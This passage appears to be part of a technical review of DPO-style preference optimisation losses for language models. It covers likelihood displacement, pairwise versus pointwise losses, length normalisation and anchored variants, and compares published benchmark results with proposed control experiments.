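The first term is large when the two sums point in the same direction. According to the theory, pairs with high scores should cause the most displacement, and the experiments supported this. Measures based on shared tokens, however, did not identify these pairs.

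The most serious case came from training Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing pairs with high CHES scores prevented this, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. This intervention is good evidence, but it changed the data, and the loss and the pairs together caused the failure.

Length is a possible confounder, because the CHES score adds up embeddings over tokens. If every token had the same embedding of length 1, a pair with 100 chosen and 200 rejected tokens would score 100 × 200 − 100² = 10,000, and a pair with those token counts swapped would score −20,000. Filtering by CHES may therefore also remove pairs with long rejected responses. A control run could remove the same number of randomly selected pairs, matched on the lengths of both responses. If refusals recovered only with the CHES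 filter, length would not explain the recovery.

### The 3D-properties

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, offer a different account of displacement, named after three effects: a drastic drop in the probability of rejected responses, a degradation into merely suppressing them, and a dispersion of probability to unseen responses. They start from the loss's gradients with respect to the two probabilities, $\pi^+$ for the chosen response and $\pi^-$ for the rejected one:

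$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi^-}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi^+}=-\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}.$$

If $\pi^+$ is 0.4 and $\pi^-$ is 0.004, the gradient for the rejected response is 100 times as large as the gradient for the chosen one. They conclude that DPO gradually loses its ability to improve the chosen response, and that probability then spreads at random over responses outside the data.

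The imbalance depends on the choice of variable, though. With respect to log-probabilities, the two gradients always have the same size, $\beta\sigma(-\beta h)$, where $h$ is the log-ratio difference from the first section. Yan and colleagues contrast DPO with reward models, whose gradients with respect to the two rewards are balanced, but DPO's gradients with respect to its implicit rewards are balanced in the same way. They also find, in their appendix, that the gradients for individual tokens are similar in size. The formula therefore doesn't explain why the chosen response becomes less likely. That requires the two responses to share something, such as the common tokens and patterns that Yan and colleagues also mention.

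Their simulation shows the predicted sequence. A small network selected from ten responses to each of four prompts. Chosen responses first became more likely and then less likely, while two responses outside the data gained probability. But the network was trained on the same pairs for up to 2,000 epochs, whereas DPO usually runs for about one.

They also trained two Baichuan 2 models on mathematics with DPO, using four sources of data. The changes below are in average log-probability per token. The last two columns give the share of 2,000 test problems for which GPT-4 awarded full marks:

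| Chosen / rejected responses | 33B: change in chosen | 33B: change in rejected | 13B: change in chosen | 13B: change in rejected | 33B: full marks (%) | 13B: full marks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan / Baichuan | −0.003 | −0.004 | −0.050 | −0.059 | 29.9 | 7.9 |
| Data set / Baichuan | +0.158 | −0.073 | +0.051 | −0.306 | 29.2 | 4.8 |
| Baichuan / Qwen | +0.002 | −0.313 | +0.068 | −0.174 | 28.2 | 4.3 |
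| Data set / Qwen | +0.057 | −0.078 | +0.085 | −0.116 | 28.6 | 3.2 |

The chosen responses became less likely only in the first row, which has the best results for both models. Even a fall of 0.05 per token makes a 200-token response about 22,000 times less likely. Displacement can therefore occur alongside good results.

Yan and colleagues attribute the success of the first row to the slow decline of the rejected responses. The 33B results fit this fairly well. But among the other three rows for the 13B model, a slower decline goes with a worse result. The rows also differ in who wrote the responses, so the quality and style of the solutions could explain the results instead.

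Changing the loss is a better test of the explanation. The paper's variant, Flex-DPO, uses a smaller $\beta$ for the rejected response (0.08) than for the chosen one (0.1), to slow the decline in the rejected response's probability. Flex-DPO got full marks on 30.1% of the problems and DPO on 29.9%, a difference of about four problems. On a second test of 1,072 problems, Flex-DPO scored 81.2% and DPO 80.2%. Both gaps could easily be due to chance, and the paper doesn't report how Flex-DPO changed the probabilities, so these results don't confirm the explanation.

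SquaredPO, from *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026), changes a different part of the loss. DPO scores a response by $\beta\log t$, where $t$ is the policy's probability for the response divided by the reference model's. SquaredPO scores it by $\beta(\log t)/t$. Suppose the chosen response's probability hasn't changed, but the rejected one's has fallen to a hundredth of its original value. With $\beta=0.1$, the input to the sigmoid is 0.46 for DPO, so the pair keeps 77% of its initial weight in training. For SquaredPO the input is 46, so training on the pair has effectively stopped.

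The SquaredPO paper reports less displacement, but it describes the method's performance as competitive with DPO and doesn't claim a clear improvement. Reducing displacement may therefore not be enough to improve the outputs. DPO-PG, which raises the probability of chosen responses, did worse than DPO on most open-ended tests.

The effect of displacement probably depends on the prompt. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO tended to harm mathematics and reasoning, and notes that such problems have few correct responses. There are many good ways to write a birthday message, so making one less likely matters less. An evaluator can test this by comparing DPO with SquaredPO on both kinds of prompt. If displacement causes the harm, SquaredPO's advantage should be larger on problems with few correct answers.

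### Where the lost probability goes

The theories disagree about which responses gain, so they make different predictions about outputs:

| Source | Responses that should gain probability |
|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Responses outside the data, at random |
| *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) | Mainly the next most likely response |
| *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) | Responses similar in meaning to the chosen one |
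| Razin and colleagues | Responses whose embeddings align with the difference between chosen and rejected |

An evaluator can sample 50 responses to each training prompt from the model before and after training, then calculate how much each response's log-probability changed. A regression can show whether the gains correlate with the initial probability, the similarity to the chosen response or the alignment of the embeddings. Sampling from both models matters because the starting model may almost never write the responses that gain most. The evaluator can then train on pairs selected to make a particular response more likely. If that response does become more likely, the result is stronger evidence than the regression alone.

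### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues examined another feature of the loss, whether it is pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss, such as DPO's, depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. A pointwise loss has one term that raises the chosen response's score and another that lowers the rejected response's.

They compared four methods of each type. Every Llama 3.1 8B run began from the same SFT model, and the researchers tried at least six values of $\beta$ for each method and up to four learning rates. They ran a similar comparison on mathematics with Qwen 2.5. The table shows the best run for each method (all results in per cent):

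| Method | Type | Divides by length | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | No | 26.8 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | No | 28.2 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | Yes | 27.7 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | Yes | 28.3 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-zero | Pointwise | No | 23.2 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | No | 23.2 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
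| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | No | 23.2 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | Yes | 20.8 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

Every pairwise method beat every pointwise one in all three columns, and the same was true for Mistral 7B. With two groups of four, complete separation like this has a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest possible. Repeated separations on the same trained models are not independent confirmations.

On Llama 8B, three of the four pointwise methods did best at the lowest learning rate tested, while DPO and IPO did best at the highest, so testing a wider range might widen or narrow the gap.

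The methods in each group differ in other ways too, so the cleanest evidence comes from keeping the score and changing only the type of loss. ORPO and ASFT form one such pair, since both use the odds of a response. The researchers made two more pairs, using the scores from AlphaPO and from a version of DPO with the KL divergence reversed (forward KL). These are the average results on six mathematics tests:

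| Score | 7B: pairwise (%) | 7B: pointwise (%) | 14B: pairwise (%) | 14B: pointwise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.66 | 29.03 | 32.77 | 30.78 |
| AlphaPO | 29.45 | 29.22 | 31.58 | 29.23 |
| Forward KL | 26.73 | 26.43 | 28.39 | 27.50 |

The pairwise version leads in all six comparisons. At 7B, the leads are 0.6 points or less, similar in size to the variation between random seeds. At 14B, they are between 0.9 and 2.4 points. The AlphaPO gap at 14B may be overstated, because the pointwise version did best at the lowest values searched for both settings, and even lower values might have improved it.

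The gap also nearly vanished on summarisation with Llama 3B, where seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons. On general instructions with the same model, the average gap was only 0.5 points on the length-controlled AlpacaEval score, but all four pairwise methods still ranked above all four pointwise ones on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval's raw win rate. However, the confidence intervals overlap at this size.

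### Prompt-specific bias as an explanation

A model can score every response to one prompt higher than every response to another. Gorbatovski and colleagues call this prompt-specific bias and suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity on removing it. Suppose the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one 2. Subtracting 2.5 from both leaves their difference unchanged, so the pairwise loss $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$ stays at 0.31, but the pointwise loss $-\log\sigma(r_w)-\log\sigma(-r_l)$ falls from 2.18 to 0.95. Pointwise training therefore adjusts the overall level of the scores even when the model already ranks the pair correctly.

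The explanation predicts little difference on easy tasks, because the model can remove the bias and still learn the ranking. On very hard tasks, the model lacks the capacity even to remove the bias, so the two types should also perform similarly. The gap should be largest on tasks of intermediate difficulty. This fits the results, but "easy" and "hard" aren't measured independently of the models' scores, so the way tasks are classified may partly reflect the results it is supposed to explain.

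A simulation with small networks tested the idea directly. Both types of loss were equally accurate at every network size when the data had no prompt-specific bias. With the bias, a gap in accuracy appeared, which was clearest in networks with three hidden units and disappeared in those with more than four. Since only this property of the data changed, the result is strong evidence that the bias caused the gap in the simulation.

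The evidence from language models is only observational. As predicted, the scores of the pairwise Llama 8B models retained more prompt-specific bias than those of the pointwise models, but the 3B results were mixed. A rival explanation is that the two losses weight pairs differently. A pairwise loss gives a pair less weight once the difference between its scores is large, whereas a pointwise loss can keep giving it weight because of the absolute scores.

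An experiment on real data could separate these explanations. The researcher would build two training sets with similar score differences within each prompt, but with average scores that vary widely between prompts in the first set and hardly at all in the second. If prompt-specific bias is the cause, the gap between ORPO and ASFT should shrink on the second set. If the gap stays the same, the weighting of pairs becomes a more plausible cause. The odds score suits this test because it varies between prompts before training, whereas DPO's log-ratios all start at zero.

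If pointwise training leaves less capacity for difficult examples, ASFT should lose to ORPO mainly on prompts of intermediate difficulty for the starting model. The published averages can't show whether it does, but the evaluator can check by comparing individual outputs.

### Length normalisation in SimPO

DPO adds up log-ratios over tokens, while SimPO averages log-probabilities. Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one 100, and every token's log-probability rises by 0.01. DPO's log-ratio difference rises by 4 − 1 = 3, and with $\beta=0.1$ its loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55. SimPO's loss doesn't change, because both averages rise by 0.01. If the rejected response were the longer one, making every token slightly less likely would lower DPO's loss.

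The gradients in Yan and colleagues' appendix imply that the division also makes SimPO's effect on each token's log-probability proportional to $\beta/|y|$. In this pair, SimPO pushes each rejected token down four times as strongly as it pushes each chosen token up, whereas DPO pushes both equally.

Both effects disappear when the two responses have the same length. So if the division explains why models trained with SimPO and DPO produce different outputs, the difference should be largest after training on pairs with very unequal lengths and shrink when the lengths are matched. If it doesn't shrink, the margin or the missing reference model is a more likely cause.

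The comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because they kept each method's original treatment of length. SimPO and ORPO, which divide by length, scored about two points higher than DPO and IPO on Arena-Hard. But SimPO was the weakest pairwise method on Qwen 14B, and the only pointwise method that divides by length came last on Llama 8B. The methods also differ in how they score responses and use margins, so the division could be helping, harming or doing nothing.

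A cleaner experiment would use four runs, repeated over several seeds:

| | Pairs with matched lengths | Equally many pairs with unequal lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Run 1 | Run 2 |
| DPO with log-ratios divided by length | Run 3 | Run 4 |

The version in the second row, which Ahrabian and colleagues included in their tuning study, keeps the reference model and adds no margin. If the explanation is correct, runs 2 and 4 should differ more than runs 1 and 3. The evaluator should report response lengths as well as win rates, because a length-controlled score could remove part of the effect.

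### When the chosen response is worse than the model's own

A preference pair ranks two responses without showing whether either is good. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model whose own responses would score 9 out of 10. If it trains on pairs whose responses score 8 and 6, making the chosen response more likely could make the model worse. This may happen in practice, because models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen responses in the UltraFeedback data set.

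Anchored preference optimisation (APO) therefore has two variants. APO-zero is for data that are better than the model's own output. It raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down is for data that are worse than the model's output. It lowers both probabilities, but lowers that of the rejected response more.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with five methods (DPO, KTO, SFT and the two APO variants) on four data sets built from the same 32,000 prompts. In one data set, GPT-4 Turbo made small improvements to the model's own responses. For example, one response stated that two of the five restaurants in a table were in Paris, and GPT-4 Turbo corrected this to three. An APO variant did best on every data set. The best combination of method and data set used the revised responses and scored 7.65 points higher than the starting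 model on MixEval-Hard, a general benchmark.

This design is useful because it varies the data and the loss separately. The pairs still differ in other ways, including how similar the two responses are, which the researchers consider the main reason for the revised data's success. This makes it hard to tell how much depends on whether the chosen response is better than the model's own.

In the pairwise study, APO-zero scored 3.7 points below DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval. APO-zero should have suited this setup, because the starting model was a weak SFT model whose responses were probably worse than the chosen ones. Differences in tuning or benchmarks may explain the conflict, or the relative quality of the chosen response may matter less than the theory suggests.

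To test this, a researcher could have a judge compare each chosen response with a fresh response from the starting model, then split the pairs into those where the chosen response wins and those where it loses. The two sets should match in response length and in how similar the two responses in each pair are. If the theory is right, APO-zero should do better on the set where the chosen response wins, and APO-down on the other. If the same variant does better on both, some other property of its loss must explain its advantage.

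The revised data could also test the theory of displacement. Small revisions produce pairs that share many words, yet Razin and colleagues warn against pairs with similar embeddings. These findings conflict only if the revised pairs also have high CHES scores. A researcher could calculate the scores and train one model on the higher-scoring half and another on the lower-scoring half, with the same loss and matched lengths. If the higher-scoring half gave better results despite more displacement, then displacement would be a poor guide to which pairs to remove.
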